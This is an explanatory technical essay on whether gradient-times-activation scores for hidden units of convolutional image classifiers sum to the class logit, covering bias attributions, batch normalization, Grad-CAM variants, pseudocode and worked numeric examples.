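# Do gradient-times-activation scores add up to the class logit in convolutional networks?

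## The scores, the logit and the question of whether they agree

Gradient-times-activation scores the internal units of a neural network that classifies images. Each unit's score is its activation on a given image multiplied by the rate at which a class score changes as that activation changes. A positive score suggests that the unit raises the class score, and a negative score suggests that it lowers it. At the classifier's last linear layer, the unit scores add up to the class score, apart from one constant. At earlier layers they are not guaranteed to do so, and the size of any gap has to be measured.

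### The network and its logits

A convolutional network passes an image through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights, and slides each filter across its input. At every position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and adds a learned constant, the bias. Each filter thus produces a map of numbers, called a channel, with large values where the input resembles the filter's pattern. A unit is one position in one channel, and its value on a given image is its activation.

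Two simpler operations come between the convolutions. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Pooling shrinks each channel by keeping only the largest number, or the average, of each small patch. The final layer is linear. For each class, it takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a bias.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) describe a network of this kind in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It has five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the other four with 256 each, followed by a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, then 1,000 outputs. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

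Those 1,000 outputs are the logits, one raw score per class. The letter f will stand for the logit of whichever class is under study. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

P_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

A class's probability is a poor target for scoring units, even though users usually want it. It can rise because the class's own logit rose or because the other logits fell. Logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities, about 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of 2 and 0. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used logits when they generated images to represent a class. They also tried probabilities, but the images were less clear.

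A class's probability also becomes less sensitive to its logit as it nears 1. The derivative of the probability P with respect to the logit is P(1 − P), which is about 0.001 when P is 0.999, so any score built on that derivative shrinks towards zero when the classifier is most confident. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) illustrates a related problem with a toy network that adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Under the paper's own scoring rule, an input of 100 on its own gets a contribution of 0.5. When both inputs are 100, each gets 0.25, although each still adds 100 to the sum. If the sum before the sigmoid is scored instead, an input of 100 gets 100 in both cases. The logit is now the standard target, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scoring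 methods, defines the output of a multi-class model as the logit from the start.

### From weights to gradients

In a linear model there is no difficulty about shares. If

f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + b

then input i supplies exactly w_i x_i of the output. Set that input to zero and the output falls by w_i x_i, whatever the other inputs are doing. Add the products together and the result is the output minus the bias.

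The weight alone is a different quantity, and people confuse the two. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the weights and choose the second investment. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the capital comes to $115,000, of which the first supplied $105,000 and the second $10,000, so ranking the investments by contribution reverses their ranking by weight.

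The same arithmetic works on images if the classifier is linear. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits with every bias fixed at zero. For every class, the products of weight and pixel summed exactly to the class score. In an image of a 3, nearly all the digit's pixels contributed positively to the output for "3", while in an image of a 6, most of the digit's pixels contributed negatively to the output for "1".

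In a deep network, no single weight links a unit to a logit, because ReLUs and pooling come in between. Near the current image, the derivative of the logit f with respect to the unit's activation takes the weight's place. This derivative is the rate at which the logit changes for a very small change in that activation, with everything else in the layer held fixed. If raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.02, the derivative is about 2. In a linear model the derivative is just the weight, but in a nonlinear model it generally differs from one image to the next.

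Substituting the derivative for the weight gives the gradient-times-activation score of a unit with activation h_i:

score_i = h_i · ∂f/∂h_i

Shrikumar and colleagues discussed this product for input pixels, where it is usually called gradient-times-input, and interpreted it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were zero. Grabska-Barwińska applied it to hidden layers, using a layer's activations in place of the pixels. The estimate assumes that the slope at the current activation stays constant down to zero, so it is inaccurate when the function bends along the way.

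### Layer total, gap and completeness

The layer total T is the sum of the scores over all units of one layer, for one image and one logit. The gap is what is left over:

T = Σ_i h_i · ∂f/∂h_i,  G = f − T

Geometrically, the gap G is the intercept of a tangent. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the class score around a given image by a linear function, w·I + b, where w is the gradient at that image. If we do the same for a hidden layer and evaluate the approximation at the image itself, the weighted part is T, so b must be G. In a linear model the intercept is always the bias, but in a nonlinear network the tangent changes from image to image, so the intercept can change too.

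*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example that shows how the gap between the total score and the output can vary with the input. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.5 and the gradient is 1, so the total is 0.5 and the gap is zero. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is zero, so the total is zero and the gap equals the whole output, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

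Scores are complete, in the sense that Sundararajan and colleagues made standard, if they sum to the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. Other names for much the same requirement include summation to delta, efficiency and local accuracy. Grabska-Barwińska uses a stricter form with no baseline, in which the scores must sum to the output itself.

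The natural baseline for a hidden layer is all zeros. If the whole signal passes through that layer and the scores are complete relative to that baseline, the gap between their total and the logit equals the logit that the rest of the network would produce from an all-zero layer. This gap is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect comparisons between images, because the total still rises and falls exactly as the logit does. A gap that changes from image to image would distort those comparisons.

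At the last linear layer, the sum of the scores differs from the logit by a constant. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of scoring a group of activations: adding it to an empty layer, removing it from the full one, or multiplying it by the gradient. They prove that when only a linear layer with a bias separates the activations from the output, the three methods give each group the same score, and the groups' scores plus the output at zero equal the output. This covers a common design in which the network averages each of its last channels over the image and feeds the averages to a linear classifier. The result holds for the logit, but generally not after a softmax or when starting from an earlier layer followed by nonlinear steps.

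In earlier layers, gradient-times-activation scores are not guaranteed to add up to the logit. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) points out that, for hidden units, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, sums to the change in output, while activation times gradient does not. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) nevertheless gives a reason to start from the simple product. It shows that, for a smooth enough model, any method satisfying completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals gradient-times-input plus a remainder, which vanishes when the model is linear. The theorem does not establish how much the remainder matters in a trained convolutional network.

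### Two meanings of "faithful"

People who call such scores faithful may mean that a layer's scores add up to the logit, or that each unit's score matches the amount by which the logit changes when that unit is set to zero (an ablation). Both hold in a linear model, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse, but in a nonlinear model either can hold without the other.

The scores can add up to the output even when one of them is wrong. An example is the function min(x_1, x_2), which Sundararajan and colleagues use for another purpose, at x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 3. A network can compute it with a single ReLU and no biases, as x_1 − ReLU(x_1 − x_2). The output is 1. Only x_1 has a nonzero gradient, so the scores are 1 for x_1 and 0 for x_2, and their total matches the output. But setting x_2 to zero drops the output from 1 to 0, so the score of 0 for x_2 is wrong.

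Sarpong and Commey use the product x_1·x_2, with both inputs at 1, to show how methods can disagree. Each input has a gradient of 1 and a score of 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by exactly 1, so both scores are right. But the scores add up to 2 while the output is 1, because adding them counts the joint contribution twice.

Ancona and colleagues define a property, sensitivity-n, that covers both meanings. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n inputs, the scores in the set sum to the change in output when the whole set is removed. This is completeness when n is the number of inputs, and when n is 1 it requires each score to match the effect of ablating that input alone. They prove that the methods they compare, including gradient-times-input, satisfy the property for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. One number per unit cannot record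 how units interact, so evidence that the total tracks the logit should not be presented as evidence about single units. Sarpong and Commey warn more broadly that scores of this sort are not in general causal effects, and that treating them as such is a major source of misinterpretation.

### Why the total matters

For many purposes, the scores don't need to add up to the logit. A heat map of the important regions of a photograph can be useful if the scores are large in the right places, even if their sum is off. Grabska-Barwińska compared explanations from networks with and without biases and concluded that completeness "is not essential for interpretability". Sundararajan and colleagues value completeness mainly when the output's numerical value matters and not just the top label, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums.

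Inhibition is another such case. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) study what suppresses a feature, meaning a pattern that some part of the network detects. Standard tools are designed to find what excites a feature. They do not carry over directly to inhibition, because a ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so lowering the input further does not change the output. A zero could mean that the image contains nothing relevant, or that it contains strong evidence for the feature and equally strong evidence against it. Hamblin and colleagues wanted images of the second kind, which they call maximally tense, but the feature's activation alone cannot distinguish them from the first kind.

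The signs of the scores in an earlier layer might distinguish images that have the same logit. The positive scores sum to an excitatory total E and the negative scores sum to −I, where I is the inhibitory total, so all the scores together sum to T = E − I. Suppose two images both have a logit of zero, but E and I are both 1 for the first image and both 40 for the second. If the scores are additive, the second image produces much more excitation and inhibition, which cancel out.

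The inference depends on the gap. If E and I are both 40 but the gap on that image is 15, the logit is 15 and the apparent balance is an artefact of the scoring. If the gap also varies from image to image, subtracting a constant can't correct for it, and ranking images by their tension becomes unreliable. The method needs additivity, but additivity alone would not be enough, since Hamblin and colleagues point out that superposition, where a network packs several features into the same units, can produce the same pattern of scores as a tense image.

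The flat-function example from Sundararajan and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because it shows that gradient-times-input can be incomplete. But that example goes from the network's input to an output between 0 and 1, such as a class probability. It may not carry over to hidden layers and logits, because a logit does not saturate as a probability does, and fewer nonlinear steps follow a late hidden layer than follow the pixels. Grabska-Barwińska published layer totals against logits for a photograph of a gazelle, but one photograph cannot show whether the total follows the logit from image to image. Testing this for hidden layers required a comparison over many images, one layer at a time.

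## How to compute the scores and add them up

Computing a layer total takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The arithmetic is simple but involves several choices, and a bad choice can make the total differ from the logit for reasons unrelated to the network itself.

### The procedure

For one layer and one class, the procedure looks like this:

```
put the network in evaluation mode
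for each batch of images:
    run the network forward, keeping H, the chosen layer's activations
    f = the chosen class's logit for each image
    D = gradient of sum(f) with respect to H      # one backward pass
    S = H * D                                     # multiply unit by unit
    T = sum of S over channels, rows and columns  # one total per image
    E = sum of max(S, 0) over the same units
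    I = sum of max(-S, 0) over the same units
    record f, T, E, I and the gap f - T
```

Evaluation mode matters because some layers behave differently during training. Batch normalization, which rescales and shifts each channel, uses the mean and variance of the current batch while the network is learning. Afterwards it uses stored values, which, as Grabska-Barwińska notes, then act as parameters. In training mode an image's logit would depend on which other images shared its batch, and so would its scores. (PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, has a separate setting called "inference mode". It turns off gradient tracking, so the backward pass fails.)

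The backward pass applies the chain rule from the logit towards the image. Grabska-Barwińska writes out the result for a ReLU network, where the derivative for a unit is a sum over all routes from that unit to the logit that pass only through active units. Each route contributes the product of its weights. One backward pass gives this derivative for every unit in every layer without listing the routes, so a run that keeps the activations of several layers can score them all at once. Each further class needs its own backward pass.

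Differentiating the sum of a batch's logits is faster than differentiating each logit separately. In evaluation mode, one image's activations don't affect another image's logit, so each image still gets its own gradient.

A network with two inputs and three hidden units is small enough to work by hand:

h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1)
h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2 + 1)
h_3 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)
f = 3h_1 − 2h_2 + h_3 + 0.5

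At x = (2, 1) the hidden layer gives these scores:

| Unit | Activation | Derivative of f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| h_2 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| h_3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The excitatory total is 6 and the inhibitory total is 4, so the layer total is 2. The logit is 2.5, and the remaining 0.5 is the output layer's bias.

The same arithmetic gives a useful check on code. At the input to the last linear layer, the gap should equal the chosen class's bias on every image, to within rounding error. If it doesn't, the code has a mistake, such as a softmax left on the end of the network.

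That mistake is easy to make with ready-made software. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, has a function that takes a network, a layer and a class index and returns one score per unit. In the documentation's example, the network returns class probabilities, so anyone who copies the example will compute scores for a probability instead of a logit. The function also doesn't add up the scores, so the user has to do it. For the layer in the example, which has 12 channels of 32 by 32 positions, it returns 12,288 scores per image.

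### Which output to score

In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) report that some implementations of Grad-CAM, a popular method, use probabilities as the target, although the original uses logits.

To see what difference this makes, write T_a for the layer total of class a's logit. By the chain rule, the layer total for class a's probability is

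P_a · Σ_b P_b (T_a − T_b)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves the same relation for heat maps. Probability scores are thus weighted differences between logit scores, and anything that raises every logit equally drops out of them. This can be an advantage. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Cai found that a logit-based map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, a boxer, while the probability-based map did not.

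But these scores still shrink towards zero when the network is confident, so their total would not match the probability even if every layer total matched its logit exactly. For example, if two classes have logits of 10 and 0, and both layer totals match, the first class has a probability of 0.99995, but its probability scores add up to only about 0.0005. In a real case from Cai, ResNet-18 labelled a photograph "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The probability-based map failed to highlight the animal, but the logit-based map highlighted it.

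Logits also have a weakness. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so training does not constrain a term t that every logit shares, even if t varies from image to image. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by adding to every logit a term that depends strongly on the units in one corner of a classifier's final pooling layer. The altered network gives the same probabilities, but its logit-based heat maps are badly distorted.

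I don't think this counts against using logits to test additivity. The distortion was deliberate, so it shows what is possible but not how large a shared term ordinary training produces. If the shared term t is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, the logit and the layer total both rise by t, and the gap between them stays the same. But the scores become harder to interpret, because a large score might belong to a unit that raises every class equally and has no influence on the decision.

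Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM. Gradient-times-activation also relies on the gradient at a single point, so the exception plausibly applies to it too.

The difference between two logits, f_a − f_b, avoids both problems because any shared term cancels and there is no softmax to flatten the gradient. Because derivatives add, the layer total for the difference is T_a − T_b and the gap is G_a − G_b. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, which introduces Melander and colleagues' CODEC method, tries this target with each image's top two classes and finds contributions about as sparse as those for the top logit alone. However, the difference only explains why the network prefers class a to class b. Checking whether layer totals follow a class's logit still requires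 scoring that logit.

Melander and colleagues normally score whichever logit is highest on each image, so the class can change from image to image. Because each class has its own output bias, the gap between the summed scores and the logit can then vary between images even at the last linear layer, where it is constant for any single class. Scoring the same class on every image removes that source of variation.

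### Which units to include

The total can account for the logit only if every path from the image to the logit crosses the chosen set of units. In the small network, leaving out h_2 would give a total of 6 for a logit of 2.5. That omission is easy to notice in a row of three units, but modern networks have side paths that are easier to miss.

In a residual network such as ResNet-50, each block computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, which reaches the addition through a shortcut. The right place to measure is after this addition, because scoring the correction alone misses the part of the signal that took the shortcut. For example, suppose the input is 1, the correction is three times the input, and the logit is their sum, 4. The correction's score is only 3, but the sum's score is 4, which matches the logit.

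Scoring the input and the correction together doesn't work either. The input affects the logit both directly and through the correction, so its derivative is 4 and its score is 4. Adding the correction's score of 3 gives 7, which counts the path through the correction twice. Each path from the input to the logit should cross the chosen units exactly once.

Melander and colleagues describe the same problem in a vision transformer, another kind of image classifier with shortcuts. They warn that contributions from units inside a block will not be complete. When they removed a whole side branch from one block, performance fell by only about 10%, because the shortcut still carried information from earlier blocks.

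Inception networks split the signal into several parallel branches and then join the branches' channels into one array. You can score this joined array, or score every branch separately and add the totals, which gives the same result. Scoring only one branch is not enough. Captum accepts a list of layers, which lets you score all the branches.

Whether to measure before or after a ReLU makes no difference. Let z be a unit's value before the ReLU and h = ReLU(z) its value afterwards. The ReLU's derivative is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so

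z · ∂f/∂z = z · ReLU′(z) · ∂f/∂h = h · ∂f/∂h

The last step holds because z · ReLU′(z) is z when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, which is h. Each unit's scores before and after the ReLU are therefore equal, and so are the totals. In the small network, the third unit has z = −1 and a derivative of 0 before the ReLU, and h = 0 and a derivative of 1 after it, so its score is 0 both times.

This relies on z reaching the logit only through the ReLU. It also relies on the shape of the ReLU. The totals before and after a smooth activation function, such as the sigmoid, would generally differ.

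### Adding up and splitting by sign

A convolutional layer's scores form a three-dimensional array. Let s_cij be the score of the unit in channel c at row i and column j. Adding over positions gives one score per channel, and adding over channels gives a spatial map with one value per position:

S_c = Σ_ij s_cij,  M_ij = Σ_c s_cij

Both lead to the same layer total, T = Σ_c S_c = Σ_ij M_ij, since the order of addition doesn't matter.

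The order does matter when you sum positive and negative scores separately. Suppose a channel scores +5 at one position and −3 at another. If you split by sign first, the excitatory total is 5 and the inhibitory total is 3. If you add over space first, the channel has a net score of 2, so the excitatory total is 2 and the inhibitory total is 0. The difference is 2 in both cases, so you can't tell from T which order somebody used.

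To study how excitation and inhibition relate within a channel, Melander and colleagues split scores by sign before adding over space, because a channel's net score has only one sign. To reduce each channel to a single number, they add over height and width first, then separate the positive channels from the negative ones, as their supplement describes. They found that positive and negative contributions within a channel had highly correlated magnitudes in early layers, and that the correlation weakened in deeper layers. They used integrated gradients, but the result suggests that adding over space first would hide a good deal of cancellation in early layers.

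To find tense images, Hamblin and colleagues split the scores at the level of single units, as the pseudocode above does, which keeps all the cancellation visible. They also make separate positive and negative spatial maps by splitting the scores before adding over channels. In some of their images, the excitation and inhibition come from different places, such as two curves at different angles. In others, they come from different channels at the same place. A single net map could show those positions as nearly blank because the excitation and inhibition cancel.

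### How Grad-CAM differs

People sometimes confuse this calculation with *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which also multiplies activations by gradients. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all positions in a channel and multiplies the whole channel by that average. It then adds the channels together and applies a ReLU to keep only the positive regions of the map.

Averaging first can change the total, and even its sign. Take a channel with two positions, activations of 4 and 1, and gradients of 1 and −2:

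- Multiplying unit by unit gives scores of 4 and −2, which add up to 2.
- The average gradient is −0.5, so Grad-CAM gives −2 and −0.5, which add up to −2.5.

The two sums for a channel differ by the number of positions times the covariance between activation and gradient across those positions. They agree if the gradient is the same at every position in the channel, as it is at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, because the network averages each channel before its linear classifier. At earlier layers, the two sums usually differ.

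In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) propose replacing Grad-CAM with the unit-by-unit product. Before any adjustment for display, their map is the spatial map M_ij. They point out that Grad-CAM can only keep a channel's pattern or flip all of it, whereas the actual gradients may strengthen one position and reverse another.

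They compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on two networks that end in a single linear layer without averaging. Grad-CAM's mean distance from the locations each network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the class. HiResCAM's distance was always zero by definition, because for these networks the "locations used" are the products of weight and activation that HiResCAM computes. The experiment still shows how far Grad-CAM departs from those products in practice. Grad-CAM was slightly better at outlining objects, with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on one of the networks, but outlining an object is a different task from accounting for a logit.

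Cai lists several methods related to Grad-CAM, and their formulas determine what their maps add up to. LayerCAM discards negative gradients before multiplying, and Grad-CAM Elementwise discards negative products. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the two methods then give the same map, and its values add up to the excitatory total E, not T. XGradCAM spreads each channel's score over the image in proportion to the activations. Before its final ReLU, its map adds up to exactly T, but the value at any one position can differ from M_ij, so a heat map with the correct total can still put scores in the wrong places.

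Captum's version of Grad-CAM leaves out the final ReLU by default, which keeps the negative values. But it still averages the gradients first, so its output doesn't generally add up to T.

### What it costs

Melander and colleagues timed the calculation for 16 layers of ResNet-50 on the 50,000 labelled photographs in ImageNet's validation set. On one graphics card, a variant that multiplies activations by normalized gradients took about 93 milliseconds per image, or 1.3 hours in total. The plain product should take about as long. Integrated gradients, with ten steps along the path from its baseline, took 293 milliseconds per image, or 4.1 hours. Ten steps need roughly ten times as many passes, but the run took only about three times as long, probably because of fixed overhead such as loading the images.

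Methods that rerun the network for every channel are much slower. Cai reports that one of them, Score-CAM, needed more than 32 hours for ResNet-50 on the same set of images, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM. Testing single units would be slower still. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 positions, so setting each unit to zero in turn would take about 100,000 forward passes per image.

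Storage can be a bigger problem than computing time. The first residual block of ResNet-50 outputs about 800,000 units per image, so storing all their scores for 50,000 images would take about 160 gigabytes at four bytes per score. Comparing totals with logits requires only f, T, E and I for each image, so the program can discard the individual scores as soon as it has added them up.

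## Why the total differs from the logit

If the calculation is correct, any remaining gap between the layer total and the logit comes from the network itself. In a network built only from convolutions, linear layers, ReLUs and pooling, the gap exactly equals the total that the biases in all later layers contribute to the logit. This equality can fail in networks that include some other types of layers.

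### An exact identity for every layer

Fix one image. Every ReLU is then either on, passing its input through, or off, and every max-pooling patch has one winner. With these states fixed, every remaining step is a weighted sum plus a bias, and a chain of such steps is again a weighted sum plus a constant. Near the current activations h of a layer, the rest of the network therefore computes

f = Σ_i w_i h_i + B

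Functions of this form are called affine. This one coincides with the tangent at h, so its weighted sum is the layer total T and B is the gap G.

To find B, follow the total through one more layer, which computes z_j = Σ_i W_ji h_i + b_j and then applies a ReLU. The ReLU leaves the total unchanged, so the next layer's total is Σ_j z_j · ∂f/∂z_j. Substituting for z_j splits this into two parts:

T_next = Σ_i h_i (Σ_j W_ji · ∂f/∂z_j) + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂z_j

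By the chain rule, the bracket is ∂f/∂h_i, so the first part is the current layer's total. The second part is the sum of the next layer's bias attributions, each of which is a bias multiplied by the derivative of the logit with respect to it. (A convolutional channel uses one bias at every position, so its derivative is a sum over positions.) If A_l stands for the sum of layer l's bias attributions, each step towards the output adds one such term, and at the output layer L the total is the logit itself:

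f = T_l + A_(l+1) + A_(l+2) + … + A_L

The totals of two neighbouring layers thus differ by one layer's bias attributions.

Srinivas and Fleuret gave this identity for the input in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). In that case, T is the sum of the pixel scores, and every bias in the network contributes. They call the input gradients and bias attributions together the "full gradient". Their proof treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which turns a network with biases into one without. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues derived the same decomposition in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), while studying why networks that are harder to fool have clearer gradient maps. Grabska-Barwińska extended it to hidden layers, so the logit has an exact decomposition at the input and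 at every layer after it.

The small network worked by hand earlier, whose hidden units h_1, h_2 and h_3 are the three ReLUs here, shows the identity at work:

f = 3·ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x_1 − x_2 + 1) + ReLU(x_2 − x_1) + 0.5

At x = (2, 1), the first two hidden units are on and the third is off. The derivative of f is 3 − 2 = 1 with respect to x_1 and 3 + 2 = 5 with respect to x_2, so the pixel scores are 2 and 5. They add up to 7, but the logit is 2.5. The biases account for the difference. Multiplying each bias by the derivative of f with respect to it gives −1 × 3 = −3 for h_1, 1 × (−2) = −2 for h_2, and 0.5 for the output. Adding these to the pixel scores gives the logit, 7 − 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

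The same numbers come out of a calculation that runs backwards. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method, starts from the logit and divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the unit's value. Ancona and colleagues prove that its basic version gives the same scores as gradient-times-input if ReLUs are the only nonlinearities. The unit h_1, for example, has a value of 2, made up of 2 from x_1, 1 from x_2 and −1 from its bias, and its score of 6 splits in the same proportions:

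| Unit | Score | Part from x_1 | Part from x_2 | Part from the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| h_2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 5 | −5 |

The last column is the part of the hidden layer's total that never reaches the pixels.

### Why the gap changes from image to image

The gap matters because it varies from image to image with the bias attributions. A bias can affect the logit only through units that are on. When a ReLU switches off, the attribution of its own bias becomes zero, and the attributions of earlier biases that fed into it change.

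*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) writes out the bias terms for a network with three hidden layers, representing the ReLU states as masks of zeros and ones. The first layer's biases are multiplied by the masks of all three layers, and the second layer's biases are multiplied by only the last two, so the contribution of an earlier bias depends on more ReLU states. Only the output bias adds the same amount to the logit for every image.

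Three inputs to the small network show what this does to the pixel total:

| Input | Hidden units on | Pixel total | Sum of bias attributions | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | h_1, h_2 | 7 | −4.5 | 2.5 |
| (3, 1) | h_1, h_2 | 8 | −4.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | h_1, h_3 | 6 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Between the first two inputs, no ReLU changes state, so the total and the logit both rise by 1. The third input turns h_2 off, which removes that unit's bias attribution of −2. The third input's pixel total is lower than the first's, but its logit is higher. At the hidden layer, the gap between the total and the logit is 0.5 for all three inputs, because the only bias after that layer is the output bias.

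Inputs with the same active ReLUs and the same pooling winners form a linear region. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that bias attributions are constant within a region but can jump at a border. The input (1, 2) lies on the border where h_2 switches. As you approach it from the side where h_2 is off, the pixel total tends to 10 and the gap to −2.5; from the other side, they tend to 12 and −4.5. The logit tends to 7.5 from both sides, so the total can jump by 2 while the logit barely changes.

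A large image classifier has so many ReLUs that two photographs will almost never fall in the same region. The gap should therefore vary between photographs, but the identity doesn't determine by how much. The changes in thousands of bias attributions might mostly cancel out, or a few large ones might dominate. The variation has to be measured, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 behave very differently.

Sundararajan and colleagues' function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat above x = 1, is another case of a switching bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that it has two biases, both equal to 1, one inside the ReLU and one outside. At x = 0.5 the ReLU is on, and the inner bias has an attribution of −1, which cancels the outer bias's attribution of 1. At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so the inner bias has an attribution of zero, and the gap between the output and gradient times input grows from 0 to 1.

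### Euler's theorem and scaling

There is a second way to reach the identity, which also helps with layers that are not piecewise linear. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λ^k. For such a function, Euler's theorem, which *Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019) applies to ReLU networks without biases, gives

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = k · f(x)

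To prove it, differentiate both sides of f(λx) = λ^k f(x) with respect to λ and then set λ to 1.

The left side is the layer total, which is the rate at which the logit grows when the whole layer is scaled up, whether or not the function is homogeneous. Raising both pixels of (2, 1) by 1% raises the logit of the small network by 0.07, which is 1% of the pixel total of 7. If the logit were proportional to the input, it would have risen by 0.025, which is 1% of its value of 2.5.

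A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, so its total equals its logit at every layer. Multiplying the input by a positive number rescales each unit's value without changing its sign. As *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes, every activation function therefore stays on the same linear piece, and doubling the image doubles the logit. Biases break this proportionality because they stay the same size when the image is scaled. Etmann and colleagues restore it by defining an altered network whose biases grow in proportion to the length of the image vector. Euler's theorem applies to this network, and the extra part of its derivative is the sum of the bias attributions.

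Functions of other degrees produce different mismatches between the total and the output. The product x_1·x_2 has degree 2, so its scores add up to twice the output, which is the double counting in Sarpong and Commey's example. The ratio x_1/x_2 has degree 0, so its scores always add up to zero. For example, at x = (6, 2) the ratio is 3, and the scores are 3 and −3.

Grabska-Barwińska tested trained classifiers on ImageNet images whose pixel values had been multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Only VGG-16, VGG-19 and one version of InceptionV1 stayed accurate up to 100 times the original values. None of these three networks uses batch normalization. Their accuracy would be expected if their logits were roughly proportional to the input, because scaling all the logits together does not change the ranking of the classes. This is only indirect evidence, since the ranking can stay the same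 without exact proportionality.

### Layers that keep the identity

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that if two functions each equal their input scores plus their bias attributions, so do their composition and their sum. A network can therefore be checked one layer at a time.

Convolutions, linear layers and average pooling pass because they are affine. ReLUs pass because they are piecewise linear with no constant term, as do leaky ReLUs, which give negative inputs a small slope instead of zero. Max pooling passes because it copies one of its inputs. The shortcuts in residual networks pass because they only add two signals. The derivative doesn't exist where a ReLU's input is exactly zero, so the proofs exclude such points. They cause no problems in practice, because software picks some slope there and zero times any slope is zero.

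Batch normalization also passes once training is over. It then computes

y = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ) · z + (β − γμ/σ)

where μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation of the channel, and γ and β are learned. (The stored σ includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The first term multiplies the input by a fixed weight. The second, β − γμ/σ, doesn't depend on the image at all, so it acts as a bias.

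This extra bias is easy to miss. If γ = 1, β = 0.5, μ = 4 and σ = 2, the effective bias is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, but code that collects only the additive parameter β would find 0.5, which has the wrong sign. The correct sum also includes μ times the derivative of the logit with respect to μ.

Srinivas and Fleuret report that in practical networks these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Batch normalization can therefore make the gap between the total and the logit much bigger, although the identity still holds. This probably explains why Hamblin and colleagues found that totals matched logits less closely in networks that use batch normalization.

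### Layers that break the identity

With some other layers, the bias attributions don't account for the whole gap. The rest depends on the activations, so a network can have a gap even if all its biases are zero.

SiLU, a smooth activation function that many newer networks use in place of ReLU, multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. At an input of 1, its output is 0.731, but Mehri and colleagues calculate that the input times the gradient is 0.928. The two differ because the gradient also includes the change in the sigmoid. GELU, a similar function, has the same mismatch.

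Srinivas and Fleuret extend their identity to such functions by treating whatever the gradient term leaves out as another implicit bias. For SiLU at an input of 1, that bias would be 0.731 − 0.928, or about −0.197. The equation balances only because the new term is defined as the remainder. Unlike a real bias, this term isn't a stored parameter, and it changes continuously with the input.

The error from smooth activations may be small in practice. SiLU is close to a ReLU when its input is far from zero. Mehri and colleagues found that correcting for activation functions changed their results for one vision transformer by less than half a percent, but those results measure how well the scores pick out important image regions, not how closely their sum matches the logit.

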